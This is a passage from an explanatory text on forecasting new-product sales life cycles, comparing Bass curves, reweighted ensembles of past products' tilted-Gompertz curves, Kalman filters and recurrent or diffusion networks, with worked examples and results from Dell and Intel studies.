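Functional models drop the fixed formula and treat the entire sales curve as the thing to predict. Lei and colleagues used one at JD.com, building each curve from simple component curves called basis functions:

expected sales at time t = c₁B₁(t) + c₂B₂(t) + … + c_K B_K(t)

Each function B describes a piece of the curve, such as an early rise or a late tail, and its coefficient c sets the size of that piece. The regression predicts the curve from the product's fixed attributes and from promotions, which change over time. The model makes a forecast before launch and revises it as sales arrive. It represents promotions as a separate function of time, so a spike in sales during a promotion need not distort the underlying curve.

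Early sales can revise the forecast for later weeks only through relationships found in past products. Suppose the prior mean is 100 units a week for the opening weeks and 60 for the later ones, with standard deviations of 40 and 30. The new product averages 160 units a week over its first two weeks. Allowing for noise in those sales, the estimate of the opening level rises to 128. If strong openings tend to go with strong later sales, with a correlation of 0.6, the later forecast rises from 60 to 73. If the correlation is −0.6, because products that start fast also fade fast, it falls to 47. Multiplying the whole curve by 1.28 would raise the later forecast to 77 in both cases.

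This flexibility requires many past products. With six basis functions, there are 21 variances and covariances to estimate, which is more than the number of products at a firm with a dozen launches. JD.com has enough past products, and on three real data sets, Lei and colleagues' method had 5% to 31% less error than the company's own model. Because the improvement varied so much, a retailer should probably test the method on its own categories before replacing a simpler one.

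Sood, James and Tellis (2008), in *Functional Data Analysis*, had earlier found that a functional regression predicted market penetration better than the Bass model. They too had plenty of data, with 760 categories from 21 products and 70 countries. A product's penetration path in a country where it launched earlier may be a much closer guide than a different product's path.

A forecaster can also keep only the parts of a formula that must be true. *Forecasting the penetration of a new product* (2000) requires only that the share of people who have adopted never falls, though the forecaster can add constraints on the curve's shape. Its example uses black-and-white television to forecast colour television. Requiring that the share never falls is safe for first purchases, but it does little by itself to determine when growth will stop, so that information has to come from the prior based on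 the older product.

### When a fixed curve helps

A fixed family such as the Bass curve is most useful when the product sells mainly to first-time buyers, word of mouth matters, and the firm has an outside estimate of the market's size. The formula then projects sales for the weeks not yet observed, and because it has only three parameters, a modest library of past products is enough to set their priors. Bemmaor and Lee's results favour a fixed family when the forecaster has one short series and wants a long forecast. Functional models have succeeded where there were many other series to learn from.

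A fixed curve shape produces poor forecasts when a product's sales don't follow it. For example, a repeat-purchase product's sales might climb along A's curve to about 250 units a week and stay there. Any Bass curve that climbs to a peak must then fall, so the forecast keeps predicting a decline that doesn't happen. By week 12, A's original curve is down to 170 units. Updating the parameters postpones the predicted decline but can't remove it, and the forecaster keeps raising the estimated market size. A Bass curve also can't fall after a launch promotion and then recover, or peak once at launch and again at Christmas. Adjusting the sales data for promotions and season first solves some of these problems, but the curve still can't fit a genuine second wave of demand.

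Zhou and colleagues compared five methods for forecasting sales of 86 Intel processors one to eight weeks ahead. A Bayesian ensemble of Bass curves had the largest average error, 80% above that of an ensemble of exponential smoothing models and more than twice that of their own neural network. They argue that restricting the forecast to a fixed family of curves limits how well it can adapt to a new product. The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the methods also differ in how they use data from other products.

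Bass-type models can be useful for processors: Wu and colleagues cut Intel's forecast errors by a third using diffusion models. Their system combined several models with outside indicators and was compared with Intel's existing process, while Zhou and colleagues' Bass ensemble was compared with more flexible statistical methods. If sales of a firm's past products mostly rose and fell once, a hierarchical Bass model is a reasonable starting point. It would have suited Dell poorly, since Hu and colleagues found that polynomials fitted Dell's launches better than Bass curves did.

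## Reweighting the life cycles of past products

A firm whose past products follow no common formula can use their sales histories as forecasts. Each completed life cycle becomes a candidate prediction of the new product's sales from launch to withdrawal. All candidates start with equal weight, and as sales arrive, the forecaster shifts weight toward those that predicted them best. The earlier probabilities for curves A, B and C came from the same calculation, except that those candidates were formulas and started with unequal weights.

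### Updating the weights

Each week, the forecaster multiplies every candidate's weight by the probability density that the candidate gave to that week's sales, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. If weekly noise is normally distributed, the new weight is proportional to

old weight × exp(−(sales − candidate's forecast)²/2σ²)

Suppose the forecaster has the histories of three past products, X, Y and Z. The new product sells 180 and then 140 units, and the noise has a standard deviation of 60.

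| Past product | Sales in week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 6 | Weight at launch | Weight after week 1 | Weight after week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 110 | 120 | 150 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Y | 150 | 140 | 130 | 100 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Z | 200 | 170 | 140 | 50 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

First-week sales of 180 are closest to Z's, so Z has the largest weight after one week. Second-week sales of 140 match Y's exactly, which then gives Y the largest weight.

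The new forecast is the weighted average of the candidates. It rises from 130 units to 132 for week three but falls from 100 to 89 for week six. The week-six forecast falls even though the product has sold more than the average candidate predicted, because the past products that opened strongly also faded fastest. Multiplying the whole forecast by the ratio of actual to expected sales, 320/290, would have raised both figures by 10%. Differences between the candidates also widen the predictive distribution. The candidates are nearly the same for week three, where the standard deviation stays at 60, but differ more for week six, where it is 70.

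The weights depend heavily on how much noise the forecaster assumes. Below are the weights for the same candidates and the same two weeks of sales under different noise assumptions.

| Noise standard deviation | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The ratio of Y's weight to Z's is exp(200/σ²), which is 1.06 when σ is 60 and 7.4 when it is 10. In the last row, Y gets 88% of the weight even though its week-one forecast was off by 30 units, or three standard deviations. The formula only compares the candidates with one another, so a large weight doesn't show that a candidate fits well.

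A forecaster can easily set σ too low, for example by estimating it from how far a past product's sales strayed from a smooth curve fitted to them afterwards. That estimate leaves out the differences between the past product and the new one, which are usually a large part of the forecast error.

Even with the right σ, the weights tend to settle on a single past product, because the calculation assumes that one of the candidates is correct. Suppose two candidates are 60 units apart every week, and the new product's true sales lie exactly halfway between them. The two deserve equal weight, but after 16 weeks, chance alone will typically have given one about 15 times the weight of the other, unless the forecaster deliberately slows the updating.

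The starting weights need not be equal either. Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, weight several experts by both their past performance and their current forecasts. Applied to past products, this method would give a larger starting weight to one whose life cycle had already predicted several other launches well.

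### The tilted-Gompertz curve

A past product's weekly sales include noise that shouldn't carry over into the new product's forecast. *Bayesian Ensembles of Exponentially Smoothed Life-Cycle Forecasts* therefore fits a smooth life-cycle model to each completed history and uses that model as the candidate. Fitting to completed histories is also much more stable than estimating a curve from a few weeks of the new product's sales.

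The model is built on a new curve, the tilted Gompertz. It extends the Gompertz curve, which researchers have long used to describe human mortality. Leaving out noise, sales at time t are

K × exp(−λδt − ρe^(−λt))

where K sets the volume and λ, δ and ρ set the shape and timing. The parameters are easier to understand through the growth rate of sales, which is

λρe^(−λt) − λδ

With λ = 0.2, δ = 0.5 and ρ = 2, sales at first grow at a rate of 30% a week. The first term then shrinks, so sales peak in week 7 and eventually decline at about 10% a week. This gives a quick rise and a long tail. A negative λ can produce the opposite shape. With λ = −0.2, δ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.05, sales climb at 9% a week or less until they peak around week 12, and by week 20 they are falling at a rate of about 45% a week.

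The Bass curve can't produce either shape, because its sales fall after the peak exactly as they rose before it. Guo (2020), in *Probabilistic Forecasting in Decision-Making*, proposes a measure of lopsidedness that compares sales before the peak with sales between the peak and the point where the sales rate returns to its launch level. The measure runs from −1 to 1, and negative values mean a slow rise and a fast fall. Every Bass curve that peaks after launch scores zero. The gamma/shifted-Gompertz curve, an extension of the Bass curve, ranges only from about −0.34 to 0.27. The tilted Gompertz ranges from −0.83 to 0.95 over the parameter values that Guo examined.

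This flexibility improves the fit to real histories. Guo, Lichtendahl and Grushka-Cockayne, in *Online Appendices for “Bayesian Ensembles of Exponentially Smoothed Life-Cycle Forecasts”*, fitted four curves to completed life cycles. The tilted Gompertz's average error was 7% lower than the next best curve's for Intel processors and 3% lower for Dell computers. With four parameters, it would be expected to fit better than the three-parameter Bass curve, but it also fit better than the gamma/shifted-Gompertz, which has four parameters, and the trapezoid, which has five.

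### Letting each candidate adapt

Reweighting doesn't change the past life cycles themselves, so if the new product sells twice as much as every past product, no set of weights gives the right forecast. Guo and colleagues' second idea is to adjust each candidate to the new product's sales using exponential smoothing, which moves an estimate part of the way toward each new observation.

Each candidate keeps two running numbers: a level ℓ, which is the logarithm of its current estimate of sales, and a growth rate b. After observing sales y in week t, it updates them as follows:

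ℓₜ = α log(yₜ) + (1 − α)(ℓₜ₋₁ + φbₜ₋₁)

bₜ = β*(ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁) + (1 − β*)φbₜ₋₁ + log τ

The expression ℓₜ₋₁ + φbₜ₋₁ is the candidate's forecast for week t, on the logarithmic scale. The first equation sets the level a fraction α of the way from that forecast to the actual figure. The second moves the growth rate a fraction β* of the way toward the level's latest growth. To forecast several weeks ahead, the forecaster runs both equations forward, treating each forecast as the actual figure.

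The term log τ makes this a life-cycle model. Because τ is below 1, its logarithm is negative and lowers the growth rate every week, so sales eventually stop rising and begin to fall. Ordinary exponential smoothing has no such term, so its trends can stay flat, rise or fall, but cannot rise and then fall. The parameter φ controls how the growth rate changes with age, and λ in the curve's formula is −log φ. When α and β* are both zero, the new product's sales have no effect on the candidate, which follows the past product's tilted-Gompertz curve exactly.

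In the Dell study, the best-performing settings for the longer forecasts were an α of 0.3 and a β of 0.0003. The parameter β is α times β*, so β* was only 0.001. With these settings, candidate Y first predicts sales of 150 units and then sees 180. Its estimate of the level rises to

150 × (180/150)^0.3 = 158

and its week-two forecast rises from 140 to 148. After sales of 140 in week two, its forecast for week three is 135 instead of 130.

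X and Z adjust in the same way. The three candidates' week-two forecasts were 110, 140 and 170 before launch, and become 131, 148 and 165 after the first week. The candidates now differ less in their current sales level, so the weights do less to correct that level and more to determine which past product's growth and decline the forecast follows.

The level adjusts fairly quickly. If the new product consistently sells twice as much as a candidate predicted, the candidate's forecast is only about 15% too low after four weeks. Because β* is so close to zero, the growth rate hardly responds to the new product's sales. In effect, each candidate keeps the past product's pattern of rising and falling sales and rescales it to match how much the new product sells.

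Such a model can follow a life cycle with more than one peak. For example, Guo applied a single tilted-Gompertz curve, with and without smoothing, to monthly Google searches for Itsmy, a social gaming network. Both versions predicted the first peak after 25 months of data, but only the version with smoothing could predict the second after 55 months.

The model also gives the forecast's range without simulation. With α at 0.3 and β near zero, the variance of log sales h weeks ahead is 1 + 0.09(h − 1) times the variance one week ahead. The standard deviation eight weeks ahead is therefore 1.28 times the one-week standard deviation. This range is for a single candidate, and differences between the candidates' forecasts widen the ensemble's range further.

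Guo says in Maryland Smith Research's article *Smith Research Develops Model to Address Product Life Cycle Forecasting* (2025) that established models were not designed for newer categories such as fast fashion, online news topics and videos. These items have short life cycles, but a firm can often learn from many similar items whose cycles have ended.

### The Dell study

Guo and colleagues tested the method on the same 170 Dell computers that Hu and colleagues had studied. They made new forecasts every week for the following 17 weeks. They didn't have Dell's confidential data on product features, so they used every life cycle that had already finished as a candidate, without trying to pick similar products. The table gives mean absolute errors in units per week.

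| Method | 1–8 weeks ahead | 9–17 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of tilted-Gompertz curves with smoothing | 298 | 447 |
| Ensemble of five curve types, including the one above | 320 | 486 |
| Quantile regression forest | 368 | 473 |
| Ensemble of tilted-Gompertz curves without smoothing | 387 | 506 |
| Ensemble of trapezoids | 407 | 558 |
| Gradient-boosted trees (LightGBM) | 463 | 518 |
| Ensemble of Bass curves | 468 | 588 |
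| Tilted-Gompertz curve with a Kalman filter | 499 | 552 |

A quantile regression forest combines many decision trees to predict the whole distribution of sales. A Kalman filter revises its estimates after each observation, by an amount that depends on how uncertain those estimates are.

Replacing Bass curves with tilted-Gompertz curves cut the error by 17% at the shorter horizon, and then adding smoothing cut it by a further 23%. At the longer horizon, smoothing cut the error by only 12%, as one would expect if it mainly corrects the current level. Reweighting without smoothing was less accurate than the forest at both horizons, so the weights alone don't explain the method's success.

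It is unclear how much the weights contribute, because none of the thirteen approaches compared kept equal weights after launch. None simply repeated the latest sales figure or used ordinary exponential smoothing either. A method that only tracks the current sales level might have achieved part of the same improvement, particularly in forecasts one to eight weeks ahead. The averages also include forecasts made throughout each product's life, so they don't show how accurate reweighting was after two or three weeks of sales.

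Adding more types of curve made the ensemble worse. Updating should move weight away from the worse curves, but it may not do so early on, because a Bass curve can match a product's early sales and still predict its decline poorly.

The Dell volumes in this study are simulated. The public data give each week's sales as a share of the product's lifetime total, so Guo and colleagues had to assign each product a volume. They started from published statistics that divide the products into five groups, with typical sales ranging from 66 to 1,021 units a week. For each product, they drew a group at random, with probabilities that depended on the length of the product's life cycle. They then drew a weekly sales figure close to the group's typical value and multiplied it by the number of weeks in the life cycle.

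All the methods were tested on the same simulated volumes, so the comparison between them is still useful. But Dell's actual errors would not have been exactly 298 or 447 units, and the test leaves out any real connection between a product's volume and the shape of its life cycle, apart from length. Products that happened to be assigned high simulated volumes also dominate an average measured in units.

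Percentage errors reduce that last problem and give a more mixed result. Guo and colleagues divide each error by the average of the forecast and the actual figure. At one to eight weeks ahead, the adaptive ensemble had an error of 29% and the forest 33%, but at 9 to 17 weeks the ensemble had the larger error, 38% compared with 35%. The researchers describe the second difference as statistically insignificant, although it is 2.4 times its reported standard error. The forest is therefore a serious alternative for Dell's longer forecasts.

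Guo and colleagues chose the values of α and β for the main results by searching over the whole study period, which could make the method look more accurate than it is. They also ran a test in which they chose the settings using the first part of the data and measured errors on the rest. The ensemble's errors were then 314 and 445 units, compared with 387 and 469 for the forest, so the ensemble was still more accurate in units.

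The ensemble also predicted the distribution of sales better than the forest, especially above the median. The appendices show that the profit a firm loses by ordering the wrong amount is proportional to the pinball loss, a score that penalises forecasts at one rate for being too low and at another for being too high. A firm like Sport Obermeyer therefore loses less profit when its forecast of the 80th percentile improves.

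Guo's earlier work suggests caution about pre-launch forecasts of cumulative sales. It used one tilted-Gompertz curve for each new Dell product, with a prior based on products that had finished selling. The 90% ranges contained the actual figure 88% of the time for weekly sales but only 64% of the time for cumulative sales. The forecasts were overconfident even though they used the scaled data, which removed the need to predict each product's volume.

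### Intel processors and social networks

Guo and colleagues' other two studies used 86 Intel processors and 161 social networks. For each social network, they forecast monthly Google searches for its name. The table shows average percentage errors, measured as in the Dell study.

| Method | Intel, 1–8 weeks ahead | Intel, 9–17 weeks | Social networks, 1–12 months | Social networks, 13–24 months |
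|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted-Gompertz ensemble with smoothing | 36% | 46% | 19% | 32% |
| Quantile regression forest | 44% | 56% | 21% | 34% |
| Tilted-Gompertz curve with a Kalman filter | 55% | 72% | 23% | 50% |
| Tilted-Gompertz ensemble without smoothing | 67% | 78% | 58% | 72% |
| Ensemble of Bass curves | 68% | 76% | 61% | 74% |

Smoothing made a much larger difference here than at Dell. Without it, the tilted-Gompertz ensemble was hardly better than the Bass ensemble, and slightly worse for Intel's longer forecasts. The better-fitting curve evidently helped little until the candidates could adjust to the new product.

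The social-network results probably make forecasting look easier than it would be for product sales. Google scales the search figures for every network, including the new one, to peak at 100, which removes the problem of predicting how large the new one will become. Searches may also come from existing users, so they measure interest in a network more than the number of people joining it.

For Intel, the ensemble's advantage over the forest shrank when Guo and colleagues chose the settings on the first half of the period and tested on the second. At the shorter horizon, the ensemble's mean absolute error was 16,620 units a week and the forest's was 16,890, a difference of about half its standard error. At the longer horizon, the errors were 22,100 and 22,910. That difference was not statistically significant either, though the ensemble's forecasts of the whole distribution were significantly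 better.

Zhou and colleagues later tested the ensemble on the same processors, using its published smoothing settings. Its average error was 17,160 units one to eight weeks ahead and 23,610 at 9 to 16 weeks, the lowest of the four existing methods they tried. Their own neural network reduced those errors by about 15%, to 14,520 and 19,960. These results are good independent evidence that the ensemble is a strong method, but that a firm with enough data can do better. The network learns from each processor's core count, clock speed and price as well as from past life cycles, so its advantage may come partly from using those details more effectively.

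### When no past product is similar

The weights always add up to one, so some past product receives a large weight even if none of them fits. If the new product had sold 300 and then 320 units, Z would have 96% of the weight with noise of 60. Z's history was 100 units too low in the first week and 150 too low in the second, but the forecast for week three would still follow Z and be 140 units. The forecast's standard deviation would still be about 60, so it would not reflect the poor match.

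The forecaster can catch this by checking the leading candidate's errors as well as its weight. If Z's history described the new product, combined errors this large would occur only about 1% of the time.

As a further safeguard, the forecaster can include a deliberately vague candidate. Suppose it assumes a constant sales level, with a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 100, and gets 10% of the starting weight. If sales in the first two weeks are 180 and 140, its weight falls to 5% and it hardly affects the forecast. If they are 300 and 320, its weight rises to 79% and it raises the forecast for week three from 140 to 255.

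Smoothing is of limited help in this situation. With α at 0.3, Z's own forecast for week three would rise from 140 to only 184. More weeks of sales would correct the level, but Z's forecast would still follow the steep decline in its sales history. If the new product sells steadily and every past product faded quickly, the ensemble will keep forecasting a decline that doesn't happen.

Zhou and colleagues extend their criticism of fixed curves to methods that depend on a finite library of past life cycles. Their network can generate paths that match no single past product, but because it also learns from past products, it may still forecast poorly for a launch unlike any of them. *Automobile demand forecasting* (2025) assumes no life-cycle curve. It describes each product by its age multiplied by its sales volume, and its model learns from that figure across products and markets. The model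 therefore needs no matching past curve, but it must still learn from other products how sales change with age.

Another approach is to exclude past products that are too different. *A Predict-then-Correct Loop* (Lei, Ma and Jackson, 2026) corrects a retailer's forecasts after five or seven days of demand. The method learns the correction from the products nearest to the target, ignoring any beyond a maximum distance. If too few remain, it creates extra training examples by slightly altering the existing demand figures and forecasts. These examples can stop the model from fitting a few days of sales too closely. They contain no new evidence about how an unfamiliar product will sell, so a forecaster using them should still report a wide range.

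Sometimes the library lacks a good match only because similar products haven't finished selling. Of the 170 Dell products, 33 launched before any other product in the data had completed its life cycle. A library of completed histories will also contain too many short-lived products at first, since the long-lived ones from the same period are still on sale. The ensemble may then predict a decline too early. Including products that are still selling, with several plausible endings for each, would reduce this bias.

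When even that leaves no similar products, Guo says a manager must rely on judgement to set the prior. The manager could, for example, draw a few candidate life cycles by hand. The triangles from the earlier Dell research suit this well because each takes only three numbers. The manager can give each triangle a starting weight before launch, then use early sales to update the weights, as with real histories.

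## Updating a hidden state with filters and recurrent networks

While an ensemble of past life cycles has to score every candidate each week, a filter keeps only a short list of numbers called the latent state. When a sales figure arrives, the filter revises these numbers and can then discard the figure. A Kalman filter calculates the revision from variances the forecaster supplies, while a recurrent neural network learns from other products' sales how to revise its state.

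### The Kalman filter

If the product has a constant weekly level, the state consists of an estimate of that level and the estimate's variance. Each week the filter moves the estimate by a fraction of the latest forecast error. This fraction is the gain, K:

K = variance of the estimate / (variance of the estimate + σ²)

new estimate = old estimate + K × (sales − old estimate)

new variance = (1 − K) × old variance

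Before launch, the sales estimate for the invented product is 100, with a variance of 1,600. The first gain is 1,600/5,200, or 0.31. Sales of 180 therefore raise the estimate to 124.6, and the variance falls to 1,108. The second gain is 1,108/4,708, or 0.24. Sales of 140 are 15.4 units above the estimate and raise it to 128.2.

These estimates match those from the earlier week-by-week Bayesian update. The gain of 0.24 is smaller than the data weight of 0.47 because the gain applies only to the newest sales figure, while the data weight applies to both weeks' sales together.

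### When the level drifts

The filter becomes more useful when the level can change. Suppose the product's true level moves randomly from week to week, with a variance of 400 (a standard deviation of 20 units). The forecaster then adds 400 to the variance of the estimate before each week's update. Before week two, the variance rises from 1,108 to 1,508. This raises the second gain from 0.24 to 0.30, and the estimate moves to 129.2.

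| Week | Gain with a constant level | Gain with drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 12 | 0.07 | 0.28 |

With a constant level, the gain keeps shrinking because old sales figures remain as informative as new ones, but with drift it settles at 0.28. From then on, the filter is the same as simple exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.28 on the latest week. Drift also makes the order of the weeks matter, because recent sales get more weight. Sales of 140 followed by 180 would give an estimate of 132, which is higher than if the order were reversed.

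Suppose a product sells 160 units a week for eight weeks and then 80 a week for four. The constant-level filter then estimates 128 units a week, and the drifting version estimates 100. But the drifting version never stops reacting to noise. If the true level is constant, the standard deviation of its error stays at about 24 units however long the product sells, while the constant-level filter's error shrinks toward zero.

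The forecaster can use past products to estimate how much drift to allow. If the level drifts with variance d, the change in sales over one week has a variance of 2σ² + d and the change over two weeks has a variance of 2σ² + 2d, so d is the difference between the two. In the example the variances are 7,600 and 8,000, which are so close that the forecaster would need many past products to measure the difference. The forecaster should also remove the average life-cycle path first, or the ordinary rise and fall of sales will look like drift.

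Drift also makes the forecast more uncertain for later weeks. After two weeks of sales, the standard deviation is 71 units for week three and 93 for week twelve, compared with 67 for both if the level is constant. But the central forecast is 129 units for every future week, since random drift is as likely to go up as down. For a garment whose sales will decline, the forecaster can apply the filter to the multiplier on the starting forecast instead of to the level, which keeps the planned decline in the forecast.

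The filter can also handle a missing figure. If the retailer loses the record for week three, the estimate stays at 129 and its variance grows by another 400. The gain in week four is then 0.34 instead of 0.29, because the forecaster is less certain of the estimate.

### Filtering the parameters of a curve

A filter's state can include quantities that can't be read directly from any single week's sales. *Kalman Filter Estimation of New Product Diffusion Models* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 1997) applied the Kalman filter to models of how new products spread, where the state includes parameters such as the Bass model's p, q and m.

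To update such a parameter, the filter needs to know how strongly it affects sales. Suppose that after four weeks of product A's sales, the forecaster knows p and q and estimates the market at 3,000 buyers, with a standard deviation of 1,000. Another 1,000 buyers would raise expected sales in week five by about 50 units. Uncertainty about the market therefore contributes 50², or 2,500, to the variance of the week-five forecast, and weekly noise contributes 3,600. If sales come in 60 units above the forecast, the filter raises its estimate of the market by

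60 × (50 × 1,000) / (2,500 + 3,600) = about 490 buyers

and its standard deviation falls to about 770. When p and q are uncertain as well, the filter divides the surprise among all three parameters, so the estimate of the market usually moves less.

This calculation treats the Bass curve as a straight line near the current estimates. It also describes the forecaster's knowledge with one central estimate and a spread around it, which fits poorly in the earlier case where the market could have had 3,000, 12,000 or 48,000 buyers. Using the logarithm of the market size helps a little, but weighting many separate curves is safer when the candidates are so far apart.

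In Guo and colleagues' tests, the adaptive ensemble also beat a single tilted-Gompertz curve with a Kalman filter. The two methods differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the filter.

### The gated recurrent unit

A recurrent neural network also revises a state at each observation, but its state may contain dozens of numbers with no assigned meaning. Zhou and colleagues use a common type called a gated recurrent unit (GRU). It updates each number in the state as follows:

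new state = (1 − z) × old state + z × candidate

The fraction z is the update gate. The Kalman filter's update has the same form:

new estimate = (1 − K) × old estimate + K × latest sales

The GRU puts a learned candidate where the filter puts the latest sales. It calculates the candidate from the latest sales and the old state, and a second gate, the reset gate, controls how much of the old state enters that calculation. The update gate also comes from the latest sales and the old state:

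z = logistic(a × latest sales + b × old state + c)

The logistic function is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training determines a, b and c, along with the corresponding numbers for the candidate and the reset gate. Real networks have many such numbers, because every element of the state can influence every gate.

The gain in a Kalman filter depends on variances and the number of weeks, but not on the sales figures, so first-week sales of 140 and 300 both get a gain of 0.31. A GRU's gate can respond to the sales figure. Suppose a simplified unit has the estimated level as its state and the latest sales as its candidate, with z = logistic(−1.6 + 2x), where x is the fraction by which sales exceed 100 units. Sales of 140 give a gate of 0.31, 180 gives 0.50 and 300 gives 0.92. After first-week sales of 300, this unit would raise its estimate from 100 to 283,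 while the Kalman filter would raise it to 162.

A forecaster should react in roughly this way if a few launches are runaway hits, and the mixture of two priors produced the same pattern. A GRU can learn this pattern from past sales without anyone specifying how common hits are. But it could also learn it from two or three lucky products in the training data, and then overreact to every strong opening.

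When the level is constant, the Kalman filter's gain always falls as evidence accumulates. A GRU has no built-in count of the weeks, so its gate can fall in the same way only if part of its state tracks how many have passed. The Kalman filter's variance also measures the uncertainty of its estimate. A GRU's state doesn't have to measure uncertainty, so the network needs an additional component to produce a forecast range.

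Some researchers have designed recurrent layers that restore these properties. *Memory by Design* (2026) derives a layer that carries a covariance along with its estimates and updates both with an exact Kalman filter for the model it assumes. Its computation grows with the square of the covariance's width. *Bayesian Recurrent Units and the Forward-Backward Algorithm* (2022) derives a different recurrent unit from probability theory and proves it equivalent to a method that also revises earlier estimates using later data. Adding these units to larger gated networks improved speech recognition considerably. Neither result shows whether such layers forecast new products better than a GRU.

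A forecaster can still check how strongly a trained network reacts to early sales by changing those sales and seeing how much the forecast moves. Raising both weeks of the invented product's sales by 10 units raises the constant-level filter's forecast by 4.7 units. If the same change raises a network's forecast by 9 units, the forecast is moving almost one-for-one with the product's own sales, and the forecaster should check whether data from past products justify that.

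### What the network learns from other products

A GRU is not given an explicit prior, but it can learn one from training on many products. Suppose training minimises the squared error of the forecast for the following week. The forecasting rule with the smallest average squared error predicts the mean of next week's sales across all products with the same prefix. Bayes' rule gives the same forecast if the prior is the population from which the training products came.

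Suppose a very large set of past products had the same averages and variances as the invented product. Those that sold 180 units in week one and 140 in week two would sell 128 in week three on average. A sufficiently flexible network trained on the whole set would learn to forecast 128 without being given the values of τ (40) or σ (60).

The training examples must include prefixes of different lengths, because the right reaction to sales changes each week. The average of the product's own sales should get a weight of 0.31 after one week and 0.78 after eight. If training scored only the forecasts made after eight weeks, it would not correct a poor reaction after two. Zhou and colleagues therefore pick a random forecast origin for each training step. Sometimes the origin is the launch, so the network also has to learn to forecast before any sales.

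The learned prior is right only for products like those in training. If a retailer enters a new category where true levels vary with a standard deviation of 80 instead of 40, the best estimate for the invented product is 147, but the network will still forecast about 128, even if it is trained for longer on the old products.

The number of past products matters as well as their type. With four weeks of sales for each of 86 products like the invented ones, a firm could narrow τ, the prior width of their true levels, only to a 95% range of about 31 to 51. The correct data weight after two weeks could then be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.59, even with only this one prior width to estimate. A hierarchical Bayesian model can include this uncertainty in its forecast range, while an ordinary network with one fixed set of learned numbers leaves it out.

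Long sales histories don't solve this. The 86 Intel processors in Zhou and colleagues' data sold for an average of 86 weeks, which gives about 7,400 possible forecast origins. These provide plenty of examples of how a processor's sales change from week to week, but only 86 examples of how processors differ from one another.

### The Conditional Diffusion Life-cycle Forecaster

Zhou and colleagues built the Conditional Diffusion Life-cycle Forecaster (CDLF), a network to forecast sales both before launch and shortly after. It first selects the past products whose attributes are most similar to the new product's and weights them by similarity. One recurrent network condenses each selected product's sales history into a fixed-length list of numbers. A second reads these lists in order of similarity, along with the weights, and condenses them into a single summary.

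CDLF adds the similarity weight to each product's list as one more number and learns how to use it, instead of simply multiplying the list by the weight. On the Intel data, this reduced the average error by only about 2%. The researchers' explanation is that a product with similar attributes may have a quite different sales curve, so multiplying can suppress a useful history.

CDLF combines the summary of past products with the new product's own attributes, such as a processor's core count and price. This combined context sets a GRU's starting state, which acts as a prior before launch. After each week, the GRU updates its state using the new sales figure and the same context. The learned weights stay fixed, so a planner can revise the forecast each week without retraining the network.

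CDLF turns the state into a forecast using denoising diffusion, a technique better known from image generators and unrelated to the Bass model's diffusion of innovations. During training, CDLF adds a random amount of noise to the actual sales figure for the week after the prefix, and a second part of the network learns to estimate that noise from the noisy figure and the GRU's state. To forecast, CDLF starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until a plausible sales figure for next week is left. Repeating this from different starting noise produces many figures, which together form the predictive distribution.

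To forecast later weeks, CDLF treats its sampled figure as actual sales, updates the state, and samples the following week. This makes sense because high or low sales in one week should change the forecast for the next. For the invented product, the constant-level filter's forecast for week three centres on 128. If a sampled path has sales of 200 that week, the next gain of 0.19 raises the estimate to 142, so that path will probably have high sales in week four too. Similarly, paths that start low tend to stay low.

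Ranges for separate weeks can't provide this. The invented product's weekly forecasts each have a standard deviation of 67 units. Treating the weeks as independent would give a standard deviation of 211 for a ten-week total, but the correct figure is 347. Adding up the sales along each sampled path gives the right spread, provided the network has learned to react correctly to each week's sales. The same paths show how high sales might peak and when, which a manufacturer needs to know to plan capacity.

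With this procedure, one bad sample affects everything after it. Training always starts from actual sales, so the network is never trained to recover from its own errors. However, Zhou and colleagues prove a limit on how far such errors can grow when the network meets certain stability conditions.

### The Intel results

In the first of two studies, Zhou and colleagues compared CDLF with four other methods on the 86 Intel processors. The table shows errors in thousands of units a week. The distribution score is the continuous ranked probability score, which is lower when a forecast gives high probability to values near the actual sales. For a single-number forecast, it equals the absolute error.

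| Method | Average error, 1–8 weeks ahead | Distribution score | Average error, 9–16 weeks ahead | Distribution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDLF | 14.5 | 10.2 | 20.0 | 15.1 |
| Adaptive ensemble of Guo and colleagues | 17.2 | 13.7 | 23.6 | 19.0 |
| Quantile regression forest | 21.0 | 17.5 | 27.0 | 23.8 |
| Bayesian nonparametric model | 26.8 | 21.6 | 33.8 | 29.4 |
| Ensemble of Bass curves | 30.8 | 27.1 | 35.1 | 32.0 |

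CDLF's distribution score was 26% lower than the adaptive ensemble's at the shorter horizon and 21% lower at the longer one, while its average error was 15% lower. At one to eight weeks, CDLF's score was 70% of its average error, close to the 71% expected of normal distributions with the right spread, compared with 80% for the ensemble. So CDLF also gave better ranges, which matters for a firm that orders to the 80th percentile.

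An error of 14,500 units is still large, about a third of the processors' mean weekly orders, which averaged 43,370.

The Bayesian nonparametric model was a weak competitor here. It is meant for individual customer records, which Intel's data don't include, so Zhou and colleagues had to assume that each customer buys at most once and guess the market size from past products. The forest and the adaptive ensemble are stronger competitors. Nobody tested a plain GRU without the diffusion step, so it is unclear whether the gain comes from the updated state or from the way CDLF generates its samples.

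The errors are averages over forecasts made at successive points in the processors' lives, so they don't show how accurate CDLF was after two or eight weeks of sales. The researchers also divided each processor's sales by its highest weekly figure, which a forecaster wouldn't know at launch.

A short 2025 conference paper by Ruihan Zhou does report errors before and after launch separately. CDLF's average error was more than 15% below the strongest competitor's before launch and more than 20% below it after "a few weeks" of sales. This suggests that CDLF doesn't just start from a better prior but also uses early sales better than its rivals do. However, the paper doesn't give the underlying errors or the exact number of weeks.

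### The popularity of AI models

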